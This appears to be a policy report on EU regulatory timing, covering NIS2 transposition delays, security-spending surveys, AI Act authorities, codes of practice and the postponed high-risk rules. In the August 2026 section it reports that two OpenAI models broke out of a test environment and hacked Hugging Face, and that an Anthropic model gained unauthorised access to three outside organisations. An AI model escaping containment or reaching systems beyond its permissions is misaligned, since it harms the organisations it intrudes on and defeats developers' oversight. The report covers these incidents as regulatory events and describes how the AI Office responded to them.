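| Security staff as a share of IT staff (median) | 11.1% | 10.6% |

Security kept its share of IT budgets in the year of the NIS2 deadline, so there is no sign that companies cut back because their governments were late. But these figures can't show whether companies would have spent more under a national law, because a company that cancelled a planned increase would look the same as one that never planned one.

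A larger jump came a year earlier. According to ENISA's *Navigating cybersecurity investments in the time of NIS 2*, median security spending doubled from €0.7 million in 2022 to €1.4 million in 2023, and its share of IT budgets rose by 1.9 percentage points. Part of the increase probably comes from a change in who answered rather than from NIS2, because the 2024 survey added sectors that the directive had newly brought in. Three of these, waste water, space and IT service management, were among the five sectors that spent the highest share of their IT budgets on security.

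The surveys also end too early, since the 2024 spending figures cover less than eleven weeks after the deadline and would miss a French company that put off its whole programme in 2025. The 2025 survey left out many of the companies with the most reason to wait. It covered only the sectors in Annex I, which excludes food producers, chemical plants and waste companies, and 83% of the organisations surveyed were large enterprises.

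In 2024, 38% of organisations expected to comply with NIS2 without extra money, 34% expected a permanent increase in their security budget, and 14% expected a one-off increase. The remaining 14% said they would not be able to ask for the extra money they needed, and among small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) this figure was 34%. An earlier law might have helped some of them, since a security manager with a binding deadline has a stronger case to put to the board, but others might still have failed to comply and been in breach sooner.

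Training for managers offers a rough test of why companies delayed. NIS2 requires it in every country, it is fairly cheap, and no national law was likely to drop it, so companies that were delaying only what might change should have started with something like this. Yet 51% of organisations in the 2024 survey said their leaders received cybersecurity training, compared with 50% a year earlier. The newly added sectors probably lowered the figure and may hide some progress. Even so, companies seem to have been waiting for a legal obligation more than for information about the rules.

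In the 2025 survey, 70% of organisations chose compliance as one of up to three main drivers of their security spending. Compliance included EU laws other than NIS2, such as the Digital Operational Resilience Act for banks. Late laws should delay some spending if legal duties drive it, but many of these organisations were in countries that had not yet passed a NIS2 law, so some may have spent in anticipation of one.

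Higher spending did not lead organisations to install security updates faster. In 2025, 63% of organisations took a month or longer to fix critical flaws in critical systems. In ENISA's 2022 survey, about 56% took more than a month. The samples differ, so organisations may not have become slower, but the figures show no improvement.

### What companies said was in the way

Philippou and colleagues also asked organisations what the main obstacle was to putting NIS2's security measures in place. The most common answer, at 27%, was operational constraints, such as old systems or industrial equipment that is hard to update. The complexity of rules across jurisdictions followed at 23%, and a lack of skilled staff at 20%.

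| Main obstacle | Large enterprises | SMEs |
|---|---|---|
| Operational constraints, such as old systems | 29% | 17% |
| Complexity of rules across jurisdictions | 25% | 11% |
| Lack of skilled staff | 19% | 27% |
| Uncertainty about how to interpret or implement the rules | 16% | 17% |
| Insufficient budget | 7% | 27% |
| Lack of management support | 4% | 1% |

Differences between national laws are a separate problem from uncertainty, because laws can differ even when all of them are final and clear. Passing the laws on time would have spared international groups some guesswork but would not have removed the differences. These differences mainly affect large companies, probably because more of them work in several countries.

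Uncertainty about how to interpret or implement the rules is closer to a good reason to wait. It was the main obstacle for roughly one organisation in six, and large and small companies named it about equally often. Some of this uncertainty would have existed even with a national law in place, since a final text can still be vague.

Old systems, missing skills and tight budgets were the main obstacle for 55% of large enterprises and 71% of SMEs. Parliament would not have solved these problems by passing the law on time, although that might have made boards more willing to pay for solutions. However, none of the six possible answers was that the law did not apply yet, so a company that was waiting for a legal duty had to choose something else.

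### Two smaller surveys

The European Cyber Security Organisation (ECSO), an industry association, published a survey of 155 practitioners from 23 countries in January 2025, when very few countries had a NIS2 law. In *NIS2 Implementation*, Čutura (2025) reports that about three-quarters of respondents' organisations had no dedicated budget for NIS2. In 34%, management was not involved at all, although the directive makes managers responsible for approving security measures.

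ENISA had found a few months earlier that 48% of organisations expected to raise their security budgets for NIS2. Together, the two results could mean that many companies intended to spend but had not yet committed the money, as the theory predicts. But the surveys asked different people different questions, and Čutura offers the more ordinary explanations that some organisations may already have met most of the requirements, while others may still have been working out what they needed.

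ECSO also found differences between national rules. Some countries wanted a first report of an incident within six hours instead of the directive's 24. A company that had built its reporting procedure around the directive would have had to change it in those countries, so the risk of wasted work was real.

CyberSmart (2026), which sells compliance services, surveyed 670 business leaders in nine countries in late 2025. Only 16% were confident that their organisation fully complied with NIS2. The main reasons cited most often for falling short were budget (20%) and a lack of information on how to implement the measures (16%).

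There are good reasons to distrust these figures, apart from CyberSmart's interest in selling a solution. CyberSmart says every respondent's organisation falls under NIS2, but only 42% chose NIS2 when asked which rules they should be complying with. Some respondents worked in hospitality and tourism, which are not among the directive's eighteen sectors. In the UK and Ireland, 24% claimed full compliance, more than the overall figure, although neither country had a national NIS2 law to comply with. The survey is better evidence that companies were confused about NIS2 than that 84% of them were breaking it.

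### Customers who ask for proof

Customers can require firms to take security measures before the law does. In ENISA's 2025 survey, 90% of organisations had some controls on their suppliers. The most common control, used by 63%, was requiring suppliers to follow security standards and hold certificates. Fewer organisations carried out risk assessments or audits of suppliers (54%) or put security requirements in their contracts (48%).

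In CyberSmart's survey, 42% of companies said that partners had asked them to prove they complied with NIS2, 41% said that investors had, and 36% said that customers or potential customers had. Only 16% said that nobody had asked yet. The exact numbers are doubtful for the reasons above, but they are consistent with ENISA's figures and with the accounts of Italian suppliers, who told Clusit that their customers' needs were making them strengthen their security.

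This pressure changes the calculation for the Spanish waste company. If it would lose a contract worth €30,000 a year in profit without the audit and the reporting system, it should buy them at once, even with a 50% chance of having to pay for them again.

Contracts can also impose security requirements on companies that the law doesn't cover. Čutura points out that suppliers below the directive's size threshold, despite having far fewer resources, may have to meet much the same requirements as their larger customers. A small software firm may therefore be affected by NIS2 earlier than a large food producer whose customers never ask about security.

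But customers can learn only so much from a certificate about what a supplier does every day. IT service providers look after the systems of many other companies, so customers have good reason to check on them. Yet in ENISA's 2025 survey, 43% of these providers had not tested their own security in the past year, and 45% took more than three months to fix critical flaws. *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026) reports that ENISA was still giving the 45% figure in November 2026. Customers' demands can lead a supplier to start a security programme, but they are a weak substitute for a supervisor who can inspect its systems.

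### A manufacturer that started from the directive

Galvão, Coelho and Campos (2026) describe in *Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation* how one large manufacturer worked from the directive's own text instead of waiting for national requirements. They do not name the company, but two of them are at the University of Coimbra in Portugal and the third works at Altri, a company in Porto.

The team first indexed the directive's provisions. It then assessed which might apply, given the company's size and activities, and catalogued those that called for technical or organisational changes. With help from the IT staff, it compared this catalogue with the company's existing security and picked the areas that needed the most work. Finally, it wrote practical guidance for these areas, including secure software development, suppliers, and "zero trust", an approach in which systems check every user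 and device instead of trusting those already inside the network.

This is roughly what the theory recommends. Most of the work was analysis and guidance that would stay useful under almost any national law, and the company did not have to guess which certificate its government would accept. However, the directive also advises governments to promote certain practices without requiring companies to adopt them, and the team had to guess whether a national law would make these mandatory. It considered them too, at the risk of preparing for duties that might never come.

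The case shows that a company can start without a national law, but not that most companies could. This company was large and worked with university researchers, whose project had public funding. A food producer with 80 employees would probably have to pay a consultant for the same analysis. Galvão and colleagues also did not set out to check whether the company complied with any law.

### The missing comparison

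ENISA has published some of its 2025 results by country. The table, drawn from the companion volume by Philippou and colleagues, compares the four countries that passed their laws on time with five that had no complete law when the interviews took place.

| Country | NIS2 law in force by summer 2025 | Median security spending in 2024 | Tested security in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Yes | €2.6 million | 88% |
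| Croatia | Yes | €1.2 million | 73% |
| Italy | Yes | €5.8 million | 83% |
| Lithuania | Yes | €1.0 million | 53% |
| France | No | €6.9 million | 90% |
| Germany | No | €5.0 million | 80% |
| Ireland | No | €2.5 million | 86% |
| Netherlands | No | €2.7 million | 65% |
| Spain | No | €5.5 million | 80% |

On average, 74% of organisations in the first four countries had tested their security, compared with 80% in the other five. This difference does not show that late laws improve security. The French organisations had much larger IT budgets than the Lithuanian ones, and large companies test more often everywhere. The survey also covered only about 40 organisations in each country, so a country's result of 80% has a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points either way.

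Comparing countries with similar IT budgets is inconclusive. The median IT budget was €38 million in Belgium and €41 million in the Netherlands, and security spending was almost the same, but far more Belgian organisations had tested their security. That is what one would expect if the Belgian law had made a difference. Italy and Spain also had nearly equal IT budgets, at €56 million and €55 million, but their testing rates differed by only three percentage points. Belgian companies may also have tested more often before their law existed.

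None of these surveys follows similar companies in countries with and without a law, so they don't measure how late laws affected security spending. Some companies may have put off some of their spending, especially on certificates and other country-specific work, but the surveys don't show how many did or how much they held back.

A study could measure this by following the same companies from 2022 onwards and comparing changes in their security spending between countries where the duties had started and countries that were still waiting, much as Dorsey did with coal plants. It would need the date each duty started, not just the date of the law, because most Italian companies did not need to have security measures in place until October 2026.

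The most useful companies to follow would be those new to this kind of regulation, such as food producers with 50 to 100 employees. They could be compared with independent food producers that have 30 to 49 employees and low turnover, which NIS2 generally leaves out. If security spending rose faster in the larger firms than in the smaller ones once the duties began, and no such gap opened in countries without a law, the law would be the likely cause.

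The researchers should also ask about general measures separately from country-specific ones, which would help to distinguish doubts about the law from a lack of enforcement. They should check results as well as budgets, for example by measuring how quickly companies fix flaws in systems visible from the internet.

Such a study would need far more companies than ENISA interviews in each country. It would need about 300 companies in each group to distinguish reliably between a group in which 70% test their security and one in which 80% do. Contracts would also distort the results. If a Belgian hospital makes its French supplier improve, the French company will seem to have acted without any law, and the study will underestimate the Belgian law's effect. Researchers could reduce this problem by choosing companies that sell mainly in their own country.

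ENISA's figures for 2023, which it collected as a baseline from before NIS2 took effect, are a useful starting point. ENISA would have to add more small companies and the missing sectors, and interview the same organisations every year. The researchers would have to use old accounts to reconstruct what the added companies spent before the law, which will become harder as time passes.

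## The AI Act duties that began in 2025 and 2026

The AI Act did not need national parliaments to pass laws before it took effect, but there were still periods when its first duties applied and could not be fully enforced. Some of these periods were part of the original timetable, which started several duties before the fines for breaching them. Others arose because member states were late. In June 2026, ten months after the deadline, two-thirds of member states had not finished naming the authorities required to supervise AI systems.

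The table shows what companies could rely on, and what they had to fear, on the day each duty began.

| Duty | Start | Guidance that day | Authority that day | Fines that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on prohibited practices; AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | None; draft guidelines on the bans came two days later | States had six more months to name one | None |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Code of practice and guidelines, both from July | AI Office, without enforcement powers | None for another year |
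| Transparency | 2 August 2026 | Code of practice | National authorities, missing in some states | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Ban on nudification apps | 2 December 2026 | Draft guidelines | National authorities, probably still missing in some states | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |

### Bans without fines

From 2 February 2025, companies could no longer sell or use AI systems for purposes such as social scoring or inferring employees' emotions. They also had to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, a duty called AI literacy. The AI Act's original text set no EU-wide fine for neglecting this duty and left any penalty to member states.

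The Commission published draft guidelines on the bans on 4 February. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's blog post, noted that the guidelines were not binding and that the Commission had approved but not yet formally adopted them. The guidelines did answer practical questions, and DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, published a summary the next day with examples for the questions its clients ask most often.

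A Belgian call centre that used software to judge from employees' voices whether they were bored or annoyed would have been breaking the AI Act from 2 February 2025. Nobody could have fined it under the Act until August 2025 at the earliest, and by June 2026 Belgium had still not appointed an authority to impose such fines.

The Act's chapter on market surveillance, which covers investigations, began to apply only in August 2026, a year after the chapter on penalties. Mätzler points out in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission therefore presented enforcement of the bans as about to begin in a press release on 30 July 2026.

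Because the AI Act is a regulation, the call centre's employees can in principle rely on it in a national court and ask a judge to stop the practice. A company under an untransposed directive does not face this risk. But few employees will sue their employer over software, so the risk was probably small for most companies.

### Who had named an authority

Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to name at least two kinds of authority. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems and can punish companies. A notifying authority approves the bodies that certify certain high-risk systems. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most states were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Many had either announced nothing or announced a choice without writing it into law.

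In the latest full count, dated 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, found that nine states had named both authorities. Another twelve had a bill, an announcement or one of the two authorities, and six had named none. Three of the nine, Italy, Slovenia and Finland, passed laws that took effect after the deadline, so at most six states met it. The total has probably risen since then, as Poland's lower house had passed its law six days before the count.

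Official figures were lower still. Only eight states had told the Commission by March 2026 which authority would be their single point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing that 高 (2026) cites in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* also listed eight in April, three of which were still awaiting a final national decision.

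The law firm CMS disagrees in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, which argues that states did send in their lists. CMS worries that there are too many authorities rather than too few. The two views may be compatible, because the 2,000 probably include many existing product-safety bodies that have no national AI law to apply yet. A company that finds dozens of possible supervisors in its country knows little more about who will supervise it than a company that finds none.

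In 2025, Ireland gave the job of enforcing the AI Act to 15 existing bodies through a statutory instrument, which a minister can sign without a new act of parliament. Germany needed a new act. An early draft gave the job to the Federal Network Agency, but Clyde & Co's *Preparing for enforcement* (2025) reported that in May of that year it was unclear whether the newly elected government would keep this plan, and that the data protection authorities also wanted a role. The cabinet adopted a bill in February 2026, six months after the deadline, and in June it still had to pass both houses.

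A state's record on NIS2 was again a poor guide to its progress on the AI Act. Ireland had no NIS2 law at the time, while Belgium and Croatia had transposed NIS2 on time but were among the six states with no AI authority at all. The Irish case fits König and Luetgert's finding that delays are longer when a measure has to go through parliament.

Naming an authority may not ensure full supervision either. Denmark's law took effect on the day of the deadline and put its Agency for Digital Government in charge. A year later, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not appointed a national supervisor and that people had nowhere to complain. Both accounts could be true if the 2025 law covered only the duties that applied at the time.

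*One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (Schrepel, 2026) maps national AI laws and bills since 2021 and finds that more than half apply the AI Act. Schrepel concludes that enforcement is now a bigger challenge for the single market than national rules are. This means that companies with the same duties are more likely to be inspected in some countries than in others.

### The same problem under the Data Governance Act

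Some member states had already been late in setting up authorities under the Data Governance Act, a regulation on data sharing that has applied since September 2023. In December 2024 the Commission sent reasoned opinions to ten states that had not named an authority or had not shown that the authority had the necessary powers.

That gap could hurt companies that wanted to comply. Under the Data Governance Act, a company that wants to act as a neutral go-between for people and businesses sharing data has to notify the national authority before it starts. In a state without an authority, it could not meet this duty because there was nobody to notify. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a missing authority mostly means that companies avoid an inspection, at least until they need a certificate for a high-risk system.

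The ten states were fifteen months late when they received their reasoned opinions. The AI Act's record looks worse, with 18 states unfinished after ten months, but the two figures are not the same measure, because the 18 comes from a non-profit's count and the ten from legal proceedings. The Commission says it may also open infringement procedures over the AI Act.

### A code of practice 23 days before the duties

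The AI Act describes the duties for general-purpose models only in broad terms and does not specify, for example, which tests a provider must run. The general-purpose AI code of practice is meant to fill in such details. It was due by 2 May 2025, three months before the duties began, but the Commission published it on 10 July, 23 days before they began.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has three chapters. The first contains a standard form for documenting a model, and the second covers copyright, including how to respect website owners who do not want their content used for training. The third, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk. Under it, providers should evaluate their models for severe risks, document how they will manage those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

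Signing is voluntary, and as Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, note, the code does not replace the law. A company that signs gets three things:

- It can use the code to show that it complies, while a company that stays out has to find another adequate way to show this.
- The Commission must take the company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.
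- The AI Office said it would treat signatories that had not carried out every commitment in the first year as acting in good faith.

Signing does not create a presumption of compliance, which under the AI Act comes only from following a harmonised standard.

About two dozen companies had signed the code by the time the duties began, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Refusing carried no penalty, but Meta has the same legal duties as other developers.

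When those duties begin depends on when the model was released. Mohrs and Zenner (2024), in *EU AI Act Member States responsibilities infographic*, explain that models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Suppose a provider released one model in June 2025 and its successor in September. The successor had to comply from its first day, although the Commission could not fine the provider over it for another eleven months. The June model has until August 2027, even if more people use it. A provider with a nearly finished model in July 2025 therefore had a good reason to release it early, though there is no clear evidence that any provider did.

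### Was that enough certainty?

Large developers probably had enough time to prepare, even though the final code came only 23 days before the duties began. They had taken part in drafting it and had seen three drafts by March 2025. The final text also came almost thirteen months before the first possible fine. By the time the duties began, a company like Google knew that the law covered it, what it could do to comply, when fines would start and who would check, whereas a Spanish waste company still does not know all of this about NIS2.

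Smaller companies had less information to work from. Many businesses train an existing model further for their own purposes, and they needed to know whether this made them providers with duties of their own. The Commission answered in guidelines on 18 July, fifteen days before the duties began. As a rule of thumb, a company becomes a provider if its extra training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Few companies come close to that, so most learned only shortly before the deadline that they had little to do.

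AI agents were harder to place under the Act. These systems carry out tasks in several steps, such as screening job applications and then emailing the candidates. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that by early 2026 the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, and that its help desk called its thinking on them "only preliminary". An agent built on another company's model falls under two sets of rules, one for the model's provider and one for the agent's provider, and the code helps only with the rules for the model's provider.

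Some critics think the arrangement is too easy on companies. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Their concern is oversight rather than certainty for companies, but if they are right, a provider that knows its duties well could still neglect some of them, confident that nobody would notice.

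The year without fines is easier to defend than the late code. Providers needed time to adapt after the final text appeared, and everyone knew in advance when the year would end. But something went wrong during that year, and the Commission could not yet use its powers.

### August 2026: new powers and a first test

In July 2026, days before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had by then applied for almost a year. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post.

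From 2 August the Commission could demand documents, test models itself, order changes and impose fines. It could also restrict access to a model, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. That is a small team to check several of the world's best-funded companies, each of which releases new models every few months.

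The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining the power to do so. In September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that "the AI Act is fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The first claim was exaggerated, since the EU had just postponed the high-risk rules and many states had no authority to enforce the rest.

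By October the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article, says the office acted because it considered the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. The Anthropic case concerned a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies received formal questions even though they had signed the code of practice.

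The AI Act may not cover these incidents. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute its reach. The duties concern models on the EU market, so they may not apply to OpenAI's agents, which escaped from an internal test. The timing of the Hugging Face attack may also prevent enforcement, because it took place before the Commission had any enforcement powers. The Commission may have to settle both points before it can fine anyone over that attack.

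In November, Uuk writes, the Commission asked the two companies for more detail, including how many incidents there had been and what they had changed since. At that point, it was not publicly known to have gone further than requesting information, and it had faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). But it had sent formal questions within a month, whereas under NIS1 it knew of no penalties anywhere more than two years after the deadline. One central authority with a start date written into the law acted faster than 28 national systems, though it also had two incidents that it could hardly ignore.

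### Labels for AI-generated content

The transparency duties began on the same day as the Commission's new powers. They include the rules on chatbots and deepfakes, and also require software that generates text, images, audio or video to mark its output in a machine-readable form.

A second code of practice, on marking and labelling AI-generated content, was much more popular than the one for general-purpose models. 高 reports that more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, were on the first list of signatories. The duties it covers are simpler and affect far more companies, which may explain the difference. Guidelines and studies of marking techniques are now available too, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

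Software already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to add the marks, while newer software had to have them from the start. Companies that use such software got no extra time. A shop that ran an advert in August with a deepfake of a film star therefore had to label it, even if the program that made the video did not have to mark it until December. A short delay like this gives companies time to change existing products while keeping the deadline clear.

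A marking method has to be effective and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible", so a provider and its supervisor could disagree about whether a mark that cropping removes from a picture is good enough.

### The ban on nudification apps

The newest ban, on ‘nudification’ apps, took effect quickly. The European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on it in May 2026 (Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026)), and it applied from 2 December, just under seven months later.

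The ban clearly covers an app whose only purpose is to undress people in photographs, but its application to general image generators is less clear. It covers such a system if intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has no adequate safeguards to prevent them. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. Guidelines could explain how well these must work, but on the day the ban began, the guidelines were still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026)). A provider could therefore be fined up to 7% of its turnover five weeks before the consultation ended.

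National authorities are the main enforcers of the ban. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), an explainer by the international association of hotlines for reporting child sexual abuse material, stresses that the ban's success depends on monitoring and enforcement. In Italy, the cybersecurity agency ACN can supervise compliance from the first day. In a state that has not named an authority, the gap period for this ban began on 2 December and has no end date.

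The short notice seems justified in this case. A company whose app makes fake nude images of strangers doesn't need eighteen months to stop, and each month of delay would have meant more victims. Providers of general image generators have a better claim to clear guidance, but most of them had reason to block such images long before the EU required it.

### What companies did

There is even less evidence on how ordinary companies reacted than there is for NIS2. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act's €35M Fines Hit Unprepared Firms August 2, 2026*, reports that 78% of enterprises were unprepared, a figure that seems to come from an April 2026 report by a firm called Vision Compliance. This is a weak source. Mills also writes that enforcement of the high-risk rules began in August 2026, when the EU had just postponed them. Many of the "unprepared" companies may therefore only have been unready for duties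 they do not have yet.

Okoro and Radeljić make the same mistake about the date in a guide for companies outside the EU that are preparing for the Act. If professional compliance writers lose track of the timetable, companies with little compliance expertise, such as a furniture maker with one chatbot, probably do too.

There is better evidence that companies want to know which rules apply to them. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve tools, most of them online questionnaires, that are meant to tell them. One had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. As with the German self-check for NIS2, many visitors were probably consultants or students, but the traffic still suggests that many people want an answer.

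Questionnaires meant to tell companies their duties under the AI Act often gave poor answers. Tao and colleagues ran six imaginary cases, including a CV-screening system and a spam filter, through eight of them and collected 48 reports. The reports usually named a risk level and some duties. But many did not establish whether the company was a provider or a user of the system, although its duties depend on that, and the advice often repeated the law instead of suggesting what to do. Tao and colleagues warn that relying on these tools may give companies a false sense of compliance. A company that acts on a wrong answer could be worse off than one that waits, because it will think it has finished.

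Some companies have kept AI products out of the EU. Tao and colleagues mention that Meta declined to release an advanced model there, citing regulatory uncertainty. Meta announced this in July 2024, before the AI Act was in force, and its main concern was data protection law. Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features from EU iPhones that year and blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. These cases show that legal uncertainty can delay AI products, but they are poor evidence that the AI Act's gap periods caused any delays.

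For now, customers may matter more than regulators. Okoro and Radeljić describe EU companies passing the AI Act's requirements on to suppliers through questionnaires, audit clauses and contracts, much as hospitals and power companies do under NIS2. Their study is based on documents rather than a survey, so it can't show how common this is. If it is common, a software firm in a state without an AI authority may already have to answer customers' detailed questions about its systems.

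## The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules

The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules by sixteen months for sensitive uses such as recruitment and by twelve months for AI in regulated products. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards were late and many member states had no authority in place to check compliance. The new law entered into force only six days before the old deadline of 2 August 2026. Until it did, companies had to decide whether to keep paying to prepare for a deadline that would probably move.

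### Standards and guidelines that came too late

The Act describes the high-risk duties in broad terms. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must train it on data that are "sufficiently representative". The Act does not specify how many women or older applicants that means, or which test would show that the software treats them fairly. Harmonised standards were supposed to supply this detail. They are voluntary, and the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation for national officials, describes using them as one part of a company's efforts to comply.

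A provider could comply without a standard, but it would have to design its own tests, defend them to an authority and perhaps redo them once a standard appeared. The lack of standards was a bigger problem for providers of facial recognition and other biometric systems. Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own products, but under Article 43 of the Act a biometric provider can do so only if it applies harmonised standards or a substitute written by the Commission. Otherwise an outside body must assess its system. A national authority has to approve that body first, and many states had not yet named the authority.

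A standard brings the presumption of compliance only after several steps. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC first publish the standard. The Commission then checks whether it accurately reflects the law and, if so, submits it to be referenced in the EU's Official Journal.

The Commission had asked for the standards by the end of April 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an "exceptional package" of measures to speed up the work. They asked for a small group of experts already involved to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. Even on this schedule, the standards would arrive at least about two months after the August deadline, and the Commission would still have to check them.

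In *What happened*, a newsletter post from before the speed-up, Adam Leon Smith blames the delay on the complexity of the standards, a tight timetable and the standards bodies' limited resources. The committee in charge also has to reach a consensus, and it is one of the largest and most diverse in European standardisation. Some of the Act's requirements had no counterpart in existing international work, so the committee could not just adapt an older text. The EU could have foreseen most of these problems when it set the dates, so the timetable was probably too short from the start.

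Companies also lacked guidance on whether the high-risk rules covered them. A system with a use listed in Annex III can be exempt if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. A tool that checks whether each job application includes a CV might be exempt, while one that ranks the candidates would not be, and many products fall in between. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on this by 2 February 2026. In July, *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Paul, Weiss, still described them as new drafts.

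### A start date that depended on support

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed that the high-risk duties start only after it had formally confirmed that companies had adequate support for complying, such as harmonised standards, common specifications or Commission guidelines. The duties would start six months after that decision for the uses in Annex III and twelve months after it for AI in products covered by Annex I. If the decision came too late or not at all, they would start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

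The table shows when two hypothetical companies would have had to comply under the proposal. One sells recruitment software, and the other sells an AI system that stops a lift when someone is caught in the door.

| Commission confirms support | Recruitment software (Annex III) | Lift safety system (Annex I) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
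| 1 September 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Never | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

If the confirmation had come early, the recruitment provider would have had six months' notice of its exact deadline. NIS1 programmes typically took 14 to 18 months, so it would have had to start work before it knew the date. If the confirmation had come in September 2027, the provider would have had only three months to apply the newly confirmed standards. Without any confirmation, it would have had to comply in December 2027 without the support that the mechanism was meant to guarantee.

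The condition could therefore only make the rules start earlier than the final dates, which applied however late the standards were.

The design was defended in a presentation to member states, held by the Council of the EU. According to the presentation, the end dates acted as a safeguard and made the timetable predictable, and the Commission would only assess whether the support was sufficient, with no mandate to specify the start date. In practice, assessing the support would have been hard to separate from setting the date. The proposal did not define "adequate" support, and guidelines alone might have been enough, so the Commission would have had a good deal of freedom over the start date.

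The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment. It called the amendments technical and wrote that there were no policy options it could meaningfully test and compare. Within four months, Parliament and Council had both settled on a different option from the Commission's.

### Why Parliament and Council chose fixed dates

National governments soon questioned the conditional start. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2026), the Council asked for their positions in a discussion paper ahead of a first compromise text, which was ready for a meeting on 30 January 2026. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, reports that the Council's position kept most of the proposal but made the Commission's two final dates the only dates.

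Five days later, two parliamentary committees backed the same dates by 101 votes to 9. The European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* gives "predictability and legal certainty" as the reason. PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline* (2026) adds that the committees believe companies need this certainty to plan investment and product development. The legal blog Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes both institutions' positions to concern that companies would not know when the rules took effect.

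Under the Commission's design, the recruitment provider could have reached February 2027 without knowing whether it had to comply that autumn or in December. It would have had to prepare for the earliest plausible date or risk planning for a later one. With a fixed date, it can book an auditor, plan its releases and tell its customers what to expect.

A drawback of fixed dates is that they rule out an earlier start. If the Commission had confirmed support in March 2027, the Act would have protected job applicants three months earlier than it now will. Parliament and Council instead gave companies the longest delay that the Commission had proposed.

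The full Parliament adopted its position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. By April the law firm A&O Shearman predicted in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that the fixed dates would probably survive the negotiations, and it expected a deal on 28 April. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the negotiators failed to agree that month and reached a deal only in May.

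Since both sides already wanted the same dates for the high-risk rules, other parts of the package must have held up the agreement. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry association, had warned about this kind of problem in February. In *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), it asked lawmakers to request a separate law that would only postpone the rules, under an accelerated procedure. The EU had postponed its sustainability reporting rules this way in 2025, adopting the delay about seven weeks after the Commission proposed it.

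DIGITALEUROPE asked for two laws because it considered the proposed changes to the Act's substance too modest and wanted more time to argue for larger ones. But with a separate law, companies would probably also have known their new deadline by the spring.

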